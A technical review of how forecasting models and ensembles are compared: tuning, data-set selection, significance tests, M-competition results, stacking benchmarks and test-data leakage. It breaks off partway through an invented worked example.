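In one example from Brigato and colleagues, tuning DLinear, a simple linear model, cut its mean squared error on the Weather data 96 steps ahead by 15%, from 0.198 with the common default settings to 0.168 after the search. Most of this reduction probably came from the input length. An influential earlier comparison had given every model 96 past values for fairness, although DLinear's developers had warned that it underfits with fewer than 336. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) got similar errors for DLinear on this task, 0.199 with 96 past values and 0.173 with 336, in *Current Benchmarking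 Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper for ICML 2026.

PatchTST still beat DLinear here after both were tuned. Its error was 0.146, 13% lower than DLinear's. Comparing the tuned PatchTST with an untuned DLinear would have made the advantage look about twice as large, at 27%.

The choice of data sets had a large effect too. Over all 14, iTransformer had an average error of 0.570, 20% below TimeXer's 0.712. Nearly all of this lead came from MotorImagery, a data set of brain signals, where iTransformer's error was 1.69 and TimeXer's was 3.65. Without MotorImagery, iTransformer was still first, but its average error was 0.483 against TimeXer's 0.486.

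Leaving out a horizon changed the winner. Brigato and colleagues took six of the data sets and removed one of the four horizons at a time. The table shows the average squared errors of four of the models.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 steps | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 steps | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
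| 720 steps | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

TimeXer's leads are below 1%, so they could easily be noise. DLinear's win comes from a single result, the exchange-rate forecast 720 steps ahead, where its error was 0.57 and the other three had errors between 1.46 and 1.64. Without the exchange rates, DLinear would have the highest average error in that row. Part of the instability therefore comes from averaging raw errors, which gives hard tasks most of the weight. The geometric mean of relative errors that Shchur and colleagues use would reduce this problem.

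Brigato and colleagues then added their own model, iPatch, to the original five. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, but a Friedman test of all six models gave a p-value of 0.95. This is no evidence that the models differ in average rank, but a comparison of this size can detect only large differences. With six models and 14 data sets, two average ranks must differ by at least 2.0 to be significant under the Nemenyi test. Four of the 14 data sets also come from the same source.

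They do claim one significant difference: iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 data sets, with a reported sign-test p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided value is 0.057, so they may have relied on Demšar's mislabelled table. They also tested all 15 pairs of models, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0033, or at least 13 wins out of 14. Arguably only this pair needed a test, because they designed iPatch to improve on iTransformer, but the result still just misses the 5% level. Three of the 11 wins were by about 0.1% or less, and iPatch's average error was higher than iTransformer's (0.604 against 0.570).

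The full table of results also gives identical errors for Electricity at 192 steps and for Weather for all five models, which must be a copying mistake. The average ranks seem to come from the correct values.

The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models, including additional baselines from the most active families of architectures. The searches alone involved training about 5,000 networks. The main conclusion is still that small changes in the set-up can change which model seems best, though the new title limits the claim to supervised models. The larger study still uses 14 data sets, so it has little more power than the earlier version to detect a difference between any two models.

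### Choosing the data sets

Removing one data set at a time shows only part of what a selective researcher could do. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) evaluated 13 forecasting methods (seven classical ones, such as exponential smoothing, and six neural networks) on 13 data sets. They then looked for small groups of data sets that made each method look best.

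By choosing which four data sets to report, a number the paper describes as typical for published studies, a researcher could present six of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and ten (77%) as one of the top three. With three data sets, seven methods could come first. With six, the share of possible winners was about 40% lower than with three, but ten methods could still reach the top three.

TCN, a convolutional network, could come first on six selected data sets, but its rank over the full collection ranged from 1 to 13. Exponential smoothing and NHITS, a neural network, had the best median ranks. Exponential smoothing was more consistent, since NHITS ranked as low as tenth on some data sets.

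The 46% is the share of methods that come first on at least one of the 715 possible choices of four data sets out of 13, not the probability that a typical paper names the wrong winner. If all the methods were equally good and their ranks random, almost every method could come first on at least one choice. The result therefore also means that seven methods were too weak to come first on any four data sets.

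Roque and colleagues call both random and deliberate selection of data sets "cherry-picking", since a small group of data sets can be unrepresentative either way. For an ensemble, the risk is greater if the researcher chooses the members and the data sets at the same time. The best protection is to fix the list of data sets before seeing any results, or to use a complete public benchmark.

### Input length and other settings

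Many papers fix the input length at 96 for every model. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues instead tuned it together with the other settings. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model, data set and horizon, and generally averaged the final results over five seeds. They compared single-channel models, which forecast each variable from its own past, with multichannel models, which also use the other variables.

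Of five input lengths between 96 and 720, 96 was best for single-channel models in only 11% of cases, while 96 or 192 was best for multichannel models in 55%. A fixed length of 96 therefore puts single-channel models at a disadvantage. It can also reverse the ranking of two models of the same kind. On Weather, multichannel Crossformer clearly beat multichannel TimeMixer with 96 past values but lost to it with 336.

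After tuning, the single-channel version of a model beat the multichannel version in 21 of 28 comparisons on seven standard data sets. PatchTST, a single-channel model from 2022, had the best average rank.

Some papers tune the input length only for their own method. Abdelmalak and colleagues describe one that tried lengths of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 for its new method and kept all baselines at 96. Lu and colleagues avoided this when evaluating ReNF by searching three input lengths for every model, but they also tuned ReNF's learning rate, number of layers and weight-smoothing strength. If they did not tune the rival models similarly, tuning could explain part of ReNF's 2–5% lead.

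Other settings sometimes matter much less. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, tests the model with six combinations of depth and width. The errors were similar on every data set except ILI, which records influenza-like illness. A baseline with a suitable input length may therefore need only a small search over other settings, at least if it is as robust to them as PatchTST.

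*Hyperparameter Tuning MLP's for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Madhusudhanan, Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme, 2024) describes a much larger search. The study trained small networks on 20 data sets with 1,620 combinations of settings and three seeds each. Input length and learning rate were among the most important settings. Longer inputs generally helped with long horizons, but short inputs were enough for monthly, quarterly and yearly series.

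Even after this search, the best network beat TBATS, a statistical method, on only seven of the 20 data sets. An extensive search can't make up for a model that doesn't suit the data, so a comparison should start from a strong single model.

Studies also report different errors for the same tuned model. The table shows mean squared errors from three studies for three tuned models on ETTh1, averaged over the same four horizons. The last column comes from *xPatch* (2024), which introduced another forecasting network.

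| Model | Brigato and colleagues | Abdelmalak and colleagues | *xPatch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.414 | 0.422 | 0.419 |
| DLinear | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.425 |
| iTransformer | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.439 |

PatchTST is first in all three columns, but DLinear and iTransformer swap ranks. iTransformer's error is 20% higher in one study than in another, a bigger difference than many claimed improvements. The hyperparameter searches may be one reason for these differences. Abdelmalak and colleagues allowed learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ and up to ten layers, and 20 trials can cover only a small part of that range. Giving every model the same number of trials may favour simple models, which have fewer settings to tune.

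How well simple models perform also depends on the benchmark. Abdelmalak and colleagues repeated their experiment on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, whose variables strongly affect each other. Multichannel models won 18 of 24 comparisons on these systems. DLinear, which had been competitive on the standard data sets, came last of ten models on five of the six.

### Design choices that differ along with the model

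Two models can also differ in ways that tuning would not remove. Moretti and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in several published networks and measured the effect on forecasts 96 steps ahead, with three random seeds.

One such choice is whether to give a model calendar features, such as the hour and the day of the week. iTransformer's original code uses them, but PatchTST's does not. On solar power data, iTransformer with these features had an error of 0.197, 12% lower than the 0.225 of PatchTST without them. Adding them to PatchTST reduced its error to 0.196, which eliminated iTransformer's lead.

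Another choice is whether a network treats all series identically or also learns some parameters for each series. Moretti and colleagues found such parameters in TimeMixer's code, in a component that normalises the data. On electricity consumption, the models' errors were:

| Model | With series-specific parameters | Without |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 |

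In their original forms, TimeMixer has a slightly lower error (0.151) than iTransformer (0.154). But iTransformer has the lower error when both models have these parameters, and also when neither does. The parameters do not always help, since they increased iTransformer's error on road traffic from 0.409 to 0.435.

Moretti and colleagues then gave simple networks the same inputs and similar tuning. A basic network of fully connected layers roughly matched PatchTST on three of four data sets, but its error was 9% higher on road traffic. Fitting a separate linear regression to each variable gave the lowest squared error on Weather. They argue that sharing one model among the Weather variables is a poor choice because the variables are different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure.

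They also discuss the objection that comparing whole models may be enough for progress if the evaluation is fair, as the M forecasting competitions seem to show. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to pick a forecaster. But to show that combining forecasts helped, the ensemble and the single model must have the same inputs and data preparation. If only the ensemble's members receive calendar features, its lead is not evidence that combining helped.

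### Rules for comparing an ensemble with a tuned single model

None of these re-runs included an ensemble, so they cannot show whether tuned single models generally beat ensembles. They show that tuning or an extra input can change a model's error by 10–15%, more than the 9% gain from the seed ensemble in the earlier example. If a comparison ignores tuning, an improvement that appears to come from averaging could therefore easily have another cause.

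The single model should get the ensemble's whole budget for training and searching. This includes the searches for each member and the members that the researcher tried and discarded. Processor hours are a better measure than the number of trials, because many search programs stop unpromising runs early. If all runs cost the same, a budget of 60 runs could look like this:

| Method | Search runs | Final runs |
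|---|---|---|
| Tuned single model | 59 | 1 |
| Seed ensemble of the tuned model | 50 | 10 |
| Ensemble of ten different models | 50 (5 per model) | 10 |

The seed ensemble of the tuned model is an important addition because its difference from the tuned single model measures what averaging adds after tuning, and its difference from the mixed ensemble shows whether using different kinds of model is worth the extra work. It is also likely to be hard to beat. With the figures from the first table in this section, increasing the search from 50 runs to 59 would improve the single model by less than 0.2%, so the last ten runs are probably better used for averaging. Even with an equal training budget, an ensemble takes more computation to run than a single model, so a user with a limit on that computation also needs a comparison in which both methods use the same amount of it.

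Researchers should make all choices using only validation data, including the settings of both the single model and the ensemble, and the ensemble's members, their number and their weights. A researcher who tries combining forecasts with averages, medians and stacking, then reports whichever has the lowest test error, is tuning on the test data.

Both sides should also have the same opportunity to retrain on the validation data afterwards. Researchers should decide in advance whether to retrain, because it does not always help. In the experiments by Madhusudhanan and colleagues, retraining reduced the error on ten data sets, increased it on nine and made no difference on one. On yearly series from the M3 competition, it raised the average MASE from 4.2 to 35.6, with huge variation between seeds.

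For every method, the paper should report the search ranges, the number of trials, the compute, the rule for choosing settings and the settings chosen. Plotting the best validation error against the number of trials also helps, because if the single model's error is still falling at the end, its search may have stopped too early. Repeating the whole search shows how much the result depends on luck in the search. Brigato and colleagues did this for some models and data sets, and the repeated searches mostly led to similar errors, with a few exceptions.

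It is reasonable to compare methods at their default settings, because many users never search for better ones. The ensemble's members then need default settings too, and the conclusion should apply only to untuned use. It also matters who chose the defaults and how. DLinear's input length of 96 came from a benchmark, and the model's developers had advised against it, so results with that setting are weak evidence about ordinary use. Developers may also have chosen their defaults after seeing results on the same public data sets, which would give newer methods an advantage on those data sets. Ordinary use is a weak reason to skip tuning when the ensemble is large, because anyone with enough computing power to train ten networks can also try ten settings of one.

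## Forecasting competitions and large benchmarks of ensembles

In a forecasting competition, entrants usually submit forecasts before they see the outcomes, and they run their own methods, so nobody risks giving a rival's method poor settings. The best known are the M competitions, named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Much of the early evidence for combining forecasts came from them, and one led to an argument about whether forecasters should use significance tests at all.

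### The dispute over the M3 competition

The M3 competition covered 3,003 series, most of them monthly, quarterly or yearly. One method averaged three versions of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, concluded that this combination was more accurate than the methods it combined. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, they considered their conclusions similar to those of the two earlier competitions.

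Makridakis and Hibon compared average errors and ran no significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), who included Hibon, later tested the main conclusions in their paper *The M3 Competition* by comparing each method with the best one and with the mean. They confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others and that complex methods were not generally more accurate, but found that the claim about combining forecasts was not proven.

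Koning and colleagues had tested whether the combination beat all of its members, including the best. Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, feared that practitioners would take the result to mean that combining does not help, even though the combination's error was 4.7% lower than that of its typical member. Armstrong argued that beating the best member matters only to someone who knows in advance which member that will be, and that this is highly unusual.

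Armstrong also listed 30 comparisons from before M3, on subjects ranging from hog prices to the survival of patients. The combined forecast beat the typical member in every one, reducing error by 3.4% to 24.2%, with an average of 12.5%. The size of these reductions is more informative than the perfect record, because nearly all the comparisons used convex error measures, such as the mean absolute percentage error, under which a combined forecast cannot do worse than the average member.

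Armstrong argued more broadly that significance tests do harm even when researchers use them correctly. Journals are less likely to publish nonsignificant results, and researchers often test a null hypothesis that nobody believes. Armstrong also cited a simulation by Goodwin and Lawton in which always correcting judgmental forecasts for bias made them more accurate than correcting them only when the bias was significant. He recommended reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, repeating studies, and pooling their results in meta-analyses.

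The journal published three commentaries: Ord's *Comments on "Significance tests harm progress in forecasting"* (2007), Goodwin's *Should we be using significance tests in forecasting research?* (2007) and one by Herman Stekler, who had worked on the reanalysis that Armstrong criticised. In his reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), Armstrong reported that all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and that readers misinterpret them even when they are properly used. Two of them did not accept that properly used tests are unnecessary. Armstrong told Decision Science News, in *Should you test for statistical significance?*, that about two years earlier he had still considered the tests useful in some limited situations.

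Armstrong was right that "not proven" does not mean "disproved", and that testing an ensemble against its average member adds almost nothing. But the confidence intervals he preferred contain the same information as a test, so his objection applies more to reporting only p-values than to measuring uncertainty.

Neither side compared the combination with a sensible way of choosing a single method, which is the practical alternative to combining. ETS, a program that selects a version of exponential smoothing for each series, later had an error of 13.34% on the same M3 series, compared with 13.51% for the average of three versions. This is only weak evidence that selecting beats combining, because the two figures are close and ETS has more versions to choose from. Still, the combination's 4.7% gain over its typical member may not be enough to beat a method that selects well.

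### Two hundred networks on the M3 series

Those figures come from Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022). In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, they used M3 to compare ensembles of neural networks with statistical methods. They tuned four kinds of network, using the end of the training data for validation, and then trained 50 networks of each kind from different random seeds. The median of each set of 50 forecasts gave four seed ensembles, and the median of all 200 gave a mixed ensemble. They mainly compared the mixed ensemble with a small statistical one, the median of the forecasts from ETS and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors.

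Their main error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error,

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}.$$

The table gives the errors in percent, first for the 1,045 monthly series with the longest histories and then for all of M3. The computing time covers training and forecasting on the monthly series.

| Method | Models | sMAPE, 1,045 series | Minutes | sMAPE, all 3,003 series |
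|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1 | 11.98 | 44 | 13.94 |
| ETS | 1 | 11.17 | 34 | 13.34 |
| Statistical ensemble | 2 | 10.97 | 78 | 13.04 |
| DeepAR | 50 | 11.25 | 9,064 | 12.71 |
| Feed-forward | 50 | 11.51 | 1,370 | 13.37 |
| Transformer | 50 | 11.36 | 1,374 | 13.42 |
| WaveNet | 50 | 11.51 | 8,872 | 13.96 |
| All networks | 200 | 10.41 | 20,680 | 12.27 |

On the monthly series, the 200 networks had a 5.1% lower error than the statistical ensemble, but only 2.3% lower under MASE. They took about 265 times as long, just over 14 days instead of 78 minutes. The search for settings, not included in those times, took another 7,289 hours.

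Both mixed ensembles beat all of their members on average. The theory does not guarantee this here, because sMAPE is not a convex measure and the networks' forecasts were combined with a median. Over all of M3, the statistical ensemble's error was 2.2% lower than that of ETS, its better member. The ensemble was also significantly better than both members in a rank test on the 3,003 series, the multiple comparisons with the best described earlier. Koning and colleagues had found this kind of evidence lacking for the original combination.

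The 200 networks were significantly better than every other method in the same test. Luck in training is unlikely to explain this, because taking the median of 50 runs removes most of it. Makridakis and colleagues also consider a lucky test period unlikely, since the M3 series start and end at different times. When they repeated the comparison from an earlier forecast origin and averaged the results from the two origins, the networks' lead over the statistical ensemble rose from 5.9% to 6.7%.

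But the size of the networks' lead depends on the method they are compared with. The statistical ensemble had an error of 13.04%, practically the same as the 13.05% of Theta, an entry in the original competition. EXP, a more recent statistical method, had an error of 12.71%. The networks' lead falls from 5.9% over the ensemble to 3.5% over EXP.

Much smaller ensembles might have done nearly as well. On the monthly series, about 75 networks gave results similar to those of all 200, with roughly a third of the computation. Over all of M3, combining only the DeepAR and feed-forward networks gave an error of 12.25%, slightly lower than the 12.27% for all four kinds. But nobody could have been sure of picking that pair without the test results. The worst pair had an error of 12.99%, so combining all four was a reasonable way to avoid a bad choice.

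The advantage also depended on the horizon. On the monthly series, the 200 networks had an 8.1% higher error than the statistical ensemble one month ahead, but an 8.4% lower error 18 months ahead. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to training, since ETS and ARIMA are fitted to minimise errors one step ahead, while the networks are trained on the whole horizon. To test this, they fitted Holt's method, which is exponential smoothing with a trend, both ways. The version fitted to one-step errors was better at short horizons, and the one fitted to 18-step errors was better at long ones. Some of the networks' advantage over the statistical ensemble may therefore come from the training target and not from the kind of model or the number of models combined.

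Combinations also did well in the 2018 M4 competition. Makridakis and colleagues report that the winner mixed statistical and machine-learning elements, and the runner-up used machine learning to choose the weights for a combination of statistical methods. The median of four fairly simple statistical methods came sixth, with an error not much larger than the runner-up's.

### Thirty-three ways to combine eleven models

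A competition compares complete entries, so it is hard to tell how much of an entry's success comes from the combination rule. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) isolated the rule in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*. They trained the same 11 base models on each of 50 data sets, then combined the same forecasts in 33 ways. The data sets contain about 90,000 series, with horizons from 8 to 168 steps. The base models were three statistical methods, five neural networks, two decision-tree methods, and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt.

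Bosch and colleagues used the last part of each series, one horizon long, as the test period and the five periods of the same length before it as validation windows. For each window, they trained the base models on the data before it and stored their forecasts. The combination rules that learn from data then used these forecasts and the true values.

The 33 rules fall into eight groups:

- Two simple averages, the mean and the median.
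- Model selection, which uses only the base model with the lowest validation error.
- Three weighted averages with weights calculated from each model's validation error.
- Three versions of greedy ensemble selection, which builds an ensemble one model at a time. At each step it adds whichever model lowers the validation error of the ensemble most, and it can add the same model repeatedly. If it picks a model in 30 of 100 steps, that model gets a weight of 0.30.
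- Eighteen linear stackers, which fit the weights numerically. The weights can differ between quantiles, steps of the horizon or series.
- Four nonlinear stackers, which feed the base forecasts into decision trees or a neural network.
- Stacker selection, which picks the best of 14 combination rules on the last validation window.
- Multi-layer stacking, which combines the same 14 rules instead of picking one.

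Multi-layer stacking trains the 14 rules on the first four validation windows and has them forecast the fifth. Greedy ensemble selection then uses those forecasts to choose a weight for each rule. Finally, multi-layer stacking refits the rules on all five windows without changing those weights. Without this refitting, the average error relative to the median ensemble rose from 0.945 to 0.950.

The next table shows the best method from each group on probabilistic forecasts, scored by a scaled quantile loss. The relative error is a method's error divided by the median ensemble's error, averaged over the data sets with a geometric mean. The last column gives the relative error for point forecasts, scored by MASE. The time is the extra training time on a typical data set after the base models are ready.

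| Method | Elo | Data sets won | Average rank | Relative error | Extra seconds | Relative error, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1000 | 3 | 5.92 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Model selection | 1049 | 9 | 5.43 | 1.001 | 2 | 1.026 |
| Weights from validation errors | 1130 | 3 | 4.60 | 0.963 | 2 | 0.989 |
| Greedy ensemble selection | 1191 | 4 | 3.92 | 0.952 | 11 | 0.975 |
| Linear stacker | 1220 | 3 | 3.62 | 0.947 | 11 | 0.975 |
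| Nonlinear stacker | 1046 | 4 | 5.43 | 1.011 | 27 | 1.033 |
| Stacker selection | 1157 | 1 | 4.27 | 0.973 | 484 | 0.967 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 1306 | 20 | 2.81 | 0.945 | 721 | 0.954 |

In Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$. Multi-layer stacking's lead of 257 points over model selection implies a win rate of about 81% across data sets, and its lead of 86 points over the linear stacker implies 62%. With 50 data sets, 62% is 31 wins, which would have a two-sided p-value of 0.12 in a sign test.

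Multi-layer stacking reduced the error by 5.6% relative to model selection, compared with 5.4% for the linear stacker. The additional layer therefore lowered the error by only about 0.2%, while increasing the extra training time from 11 seconds to 12 minutes. It helped more with point forecasts, where it lowered the error by 2.2% relative to the linear stacker.

The simple median did much worse than the linear stacker, contrary to the forecast combination puzzle. Bosch and colleagues point out that the puzzle came from work with small data sets, statistical models and point forecasts. The amount of data probably matters most. Their best linear stacker for point forecasts needs only one weight per base model for a whole data set. On the hourly electricity data, it can estimate those 11 weights from 321 series, 48 steps and five windows, or 77,040 errors per model. Many of these errors are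 correlated, but they still provide far more information than an economist has with 30 past forecasts of inflation.

The nonlinear stackers, whose weights are more flexible, did worse than the median on average. They benefited most from additional validation windows, which suggests that they had too little data. Multi-layer stacking still often gave weight to a nonlinear stacker, because that stacker did very well on a few data sets. Multi-layer stacking tended to do poorly on the 11 data sets where the rules differed most in accuracy. Bosch and colleagues suspect that one validation window was too little to set the last layer's weights on those data sets.

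### Rank tests on the eight methods

The average ranks in the table are enough for a Friedman test and a Nemenyi test, with $k=8$ methods and $N=50$ data sets. The squared average ranks sum to 169.78, so

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12\times50}{8\times9}\,(169.78-162)=64.8,\qquad CD=3.031\sqrt{\frac{8\times9}{6\times50}}=1.485.$$

The Friedman statistic exceeds its critical value of 14.07, so the eight methods do not all perform equally. The next table compares multi-layer stacking with each of the others. Each p-value comes from dividing the gap in average rank by its standard error, 0.490. Holm's correction is appropriate because multi-layer stacking was the method that Bosch and colleagues set out to test.

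| Compared with | Gap in average rank | Significant (Nemenyi) | p-value | Significant (Holm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.11 | yes | below 0.001 | yes |
| Model selection | 2.62 | yes | below 0.001 | yes |
| Nonlinear stacker | 2.62 | yes | below 0.001 | yes |
| Weights from validation errors | 1.79 | yes | below 0.001 | yes |
| Stacker selection | 1.46 | no | 0.003 | yes |
| Greedy ensemble selection | 1.11 | no | 0.023 | yes |
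| Linear stacker | 0.81 | no | 0.098 | no |

Neither test finds a significant difference between multi-layer stacking and the linear stacker. If the gap stayed at 0.81, the Nemenyi test would need about 170 data sets to find it significant. For point forecasts, multi-layer stacking is significantly better than the same four methods under the Nemenyi test. Holm's correction finds no significant difference from the other three, so the result for greedy ensemble selection in the table is fragile.

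The linear stacker is also significantly better than model selection and the median, with gaps of 1.81 and 2.30. On this benchmark, the evidence that learned weights beat these simpler rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding another layer helps.

The gap in rank between any two methods depends on the other six, which is the weakness Benavoli and colleagues identified. Wilcoxon tests on the errors from each data set would avoid this problem. Bosch and colleagues published those errors, so other researchers could run the tests.

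A more specific problem is that they represented each group by the method with the best average rank on the test data. The linear stacker was chosen this way from 18 versions, so it may have ranked best partly by luck, while model selection had only one version. If the 18 were equally good and their ranks were independent, picking the best would improve its average rank by about 0.6, a third of its lead over model selection. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the linear stackers resemble each other and would tend to be lucky on the same data sets.

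This selection does not explain multi-layer stacking's lead, because that method had only one version and the search helped its rivals. Bosch and colleagues also fixed the list of 14 rules before running any experiments, which protects against another form of tuning on the test data.

The 50 data sets are not fully independent either. Six record the energy use of buildings in one collection, and five come from the M4 competition. Grouping them by source gives about 34 groups. With one observation per group, the critical difference would be 1.80, and if the average ranks stayed the same, multi-layer stacking would still be significantly ahead of model selection.

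Every method used one random seed and one forecast origin per data set. With 50 data sets, the single seed matters little except for the pretrained model.

### The missing tuned model

Bosch and colleagues ran all 11 base models with default settings, so "model selection" means choosing the best of 11 untuned models. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an ensemble beats a tuned single model.

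They do not expect tuning to change their main conclusions, because the results were stable when they removed the five strongest base models, including Chronos-Bolt. Multi-layer stacking still ranked first, but its lead over model selection grew from 5.6% to 10.5%, mainly because model selection got worse relative to the median. This suggests that stronger single models might reduce the advantage of combining, which is a reason to add a tuned single model to the comparison.

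To match the ensemble, such a model would need an error 5.6% lower than that of model selection. This seems possible on some data sets, since tuning sometimes changed a model's error by 10–15% in the re-runs of published comparisons. Tuning the ensemble's members would presumably improve the ensemble too. But the ensemble already used a lot of computing time, with eleven models and five validation windows requiring 55 fits per data set, although a few of these, such as those of the seasonal naive forecast, took almost no time. Someone with the same computing time could have searched many settings of one or two good models.

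### Smaller ensembles and changing weights

The extra seconds in the table leave out most of an ensemble's computation, which goes into training and running its members. In *The cost of ensembling*, published in 2025, Marco Zanotti weighed this computation against accuracy on two large retail data sets, M5 and VN1, with ten base models and eight ensembles. The ensembles consistently improved accuracy, especially for probabilistic forecasts, but the larger ones were computationally demanding. Ensembles of two or three models were often nearly as accurate as the best. Retraining less often also saved a lot of computation and hardly affected point forecasts.

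This fits the theory, in which most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few members, and the M3 results, where two kinds of network did as well as four. However, two retail data sets are a narrow basis for a general claim. Bosch and colleagues have much broader evidence that ensembles of many different models do well, but they did not search for the smallest ensemble that was good enough.

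Another way to improve an ensemble is to let its weights change over time. In their 2023 paper *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, Vitor Cerqueira and Luis Torgo tested such dynamic ensembles with 30 base models on 3,568 series. Windowing and arbitrating had the best average ranks. Windowing gives more weight to models with small recent errors, while arbitrating trains an additional model to predict how large each member's error will be. But as the forecast horizon grew, most of the dynamic methods struggled to beat equal weights.

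One likely reason is that the information gets old. When forecasting 18 months ahead, a forecaster can only check the models' 18-month forecasts made at least a year and a half ago, and a different model may have become the best since then. Bosch and colleagues found that model selection worked best with only the most recent validation window, which suggests that older errors were a poor guide to the test period.

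The two studies do not contradict each other. Most of the rules that did well in the larger benchmark learned fixed weights from many series at once, while a dynamic ensemble keeps re-estimating its weights from recent errors. Equal weights are still a sensible baseline for any learned combination, particularly when the horizon is long and the data set has few series.

### Pretrained models and leaked test data

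Single pretrained models have become strong rivals to ensembles because they can forecast a new series without training on it. In the 2025 results of *fev-bench*, Chronos-2 and other single pretrained models finished ahead of an ensemble of statistical models. This is good evidence against that ensemble, but not against combining models in general, because none of its members was pretrained. In the multi-layer stacking study, the 11 base models included Chronos-Bolt, the strongest individually, and combining them still reduced the error by about 5% relative to selecting one model.

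When a comparison includes a pretrained model, the test data may have been in that model's training data. This problem, called leakage, affects ordinary models much less. Pretrained models and benchmarks draw on many of the same public collections. The M3 data, for example, have been public since soon after the competition, so the developers of any recent model could have trained it on them.

A leak on a few data sets can create a lead as large as the gains from combining forecasts. Suppose a benchmark has 50 data sets, and a pretrained model has seen the test values of ten of them. If this lowers its error by 20% on those ten and does not affect the rest, its geometric mean error falls by $1-0.8^{10/50}=4.4\%$. Resampling the data sets, running a rank test or adding seeds would not reveal the leak.

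Leakage can also distort an ensemble that contains a pretrained model. If the model was trained on the validation windows but not the test period, its validation error will be too low. A stacker will then give the model too much weight, and the ensemble will forecast worse than it could have. If the model was trained on the test period too, the ensemble will look better than it is.

This could have happened in the multi-layer stacking study, because its 50 data sets come from collections assembled for the papers that introduced Chronos and Moirai, another pretrained model. But leakage probably does not explain the main result, because multi-layer stacking also ranked first without Chronos-Bolt.

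Even when every test series is removed from the training data, a model can still learn about the test period from other series. A model trained on other series from the spring of 2020 has learned that demand for travel collapsed then. It may forecast the collapse in a test series it has never seen, which no forecaster could have done in early 2020. The only safe rule is that all training data must end before the test period begins. Few public benchmarks can enforce this for pretrained models, whose training data often extend past the start of the test period.

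### Forecasts made before the outcome

Some evaluations avoid leakage completely by collecting forecasts before anyone can know the outcomes. In the M6 competition, which began in 2022, teams forecast the returns of 100 stocks and funds every four weeks for a year. TS-Arena, which Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues introduced in 2025, does something similar for pretrained models, starting with series from the energy sector. It requires forecasts to be registered while the data are still arriving and scores them once the true values exist.

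The best live evidence about ensembles comes from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups sent weekly forecasts of deaths in the United States to a shared hub, which combined them into an ensemble. Cramer, Ray and colleagues reported in 2022 that the ensemble was more consistently accurate between April 2020 and October 2021 than any of the 27 individual models whose forecasts were submitted regularly. About a third of those models did no better than a naive baseline. Each group had built and adjusted its own model, so the comparison did not rely on outsiders running the models at default settings.

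The hub's forecasts all concern one disease in one country over 18 months. The same few waves of infection affected every state, so the thousands of scored forecasts amount to far fewer independent observations. They are stronger evidence for combining forecasts in an epidemic, when it is hard to know which model to trust, than for combining forecasts of electricity demand or retail sales.

Live benchmarks also need time to accumulate evidence. Day-ahead forecasts give 365 non-overlapping test windows a year, while 12-month forecasts give only one. At long horizons, a live comparison would take many years to detect the differences of a few percent that separate good ensembles from good single models. Researchers will probably have to keep testing long-horizon forecasts on past data, with models whose training data can be shown to end before the test period.

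## A full comparison worked through with numbers

The benchmark of 33 combination rules had no tuned single model. The invented study below compares one with a seed ensemble. The researcher writes down these decisions before training anything:

- The claim is that a seed ensemble of ten networks has a lower MASE than one tuned network of the same design, on new data sets similar to the ones tested.
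- The unit of analysis is the data set. There are eight, each from a different source.
- Each method gets 60 training runs per data set, divided between searching and final runs as in the earlier budget table.
- Five replications repeat the whole procedure with new seeds, including the search. This takes 4,800 training runs in total.
- The main test is a two-sided $t$-test at the 5% level on the eight data-set means.
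- The equivalence margin is 1%. The ensemble costs about ten times as much to run, and its intended user would not pay that for a smaller gain.

For each data set and replication, the researcher calculates

$$x=100\times\ln\frac{\text{ensemble error}}{\text{single-model error}}.$$

A value of −2 means the ensemble's error is 2.0% lower. For small differences, the logarithm is almost the same as a percentage. It also gives equal weight to a halving and a doubling of the error.

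### Three tests of the same eight numbers

Here are the results, averaged over the five replications:

| Data set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −3 | −2 | −4 | +1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 | −2.0 |

The standard deviation of the eight values is 1.96, so the standard error of their mean is $1.96/\sqrt8=0.694$ and $t=-2.0/0.694=-2.88$. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.64 to −0.36.

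| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
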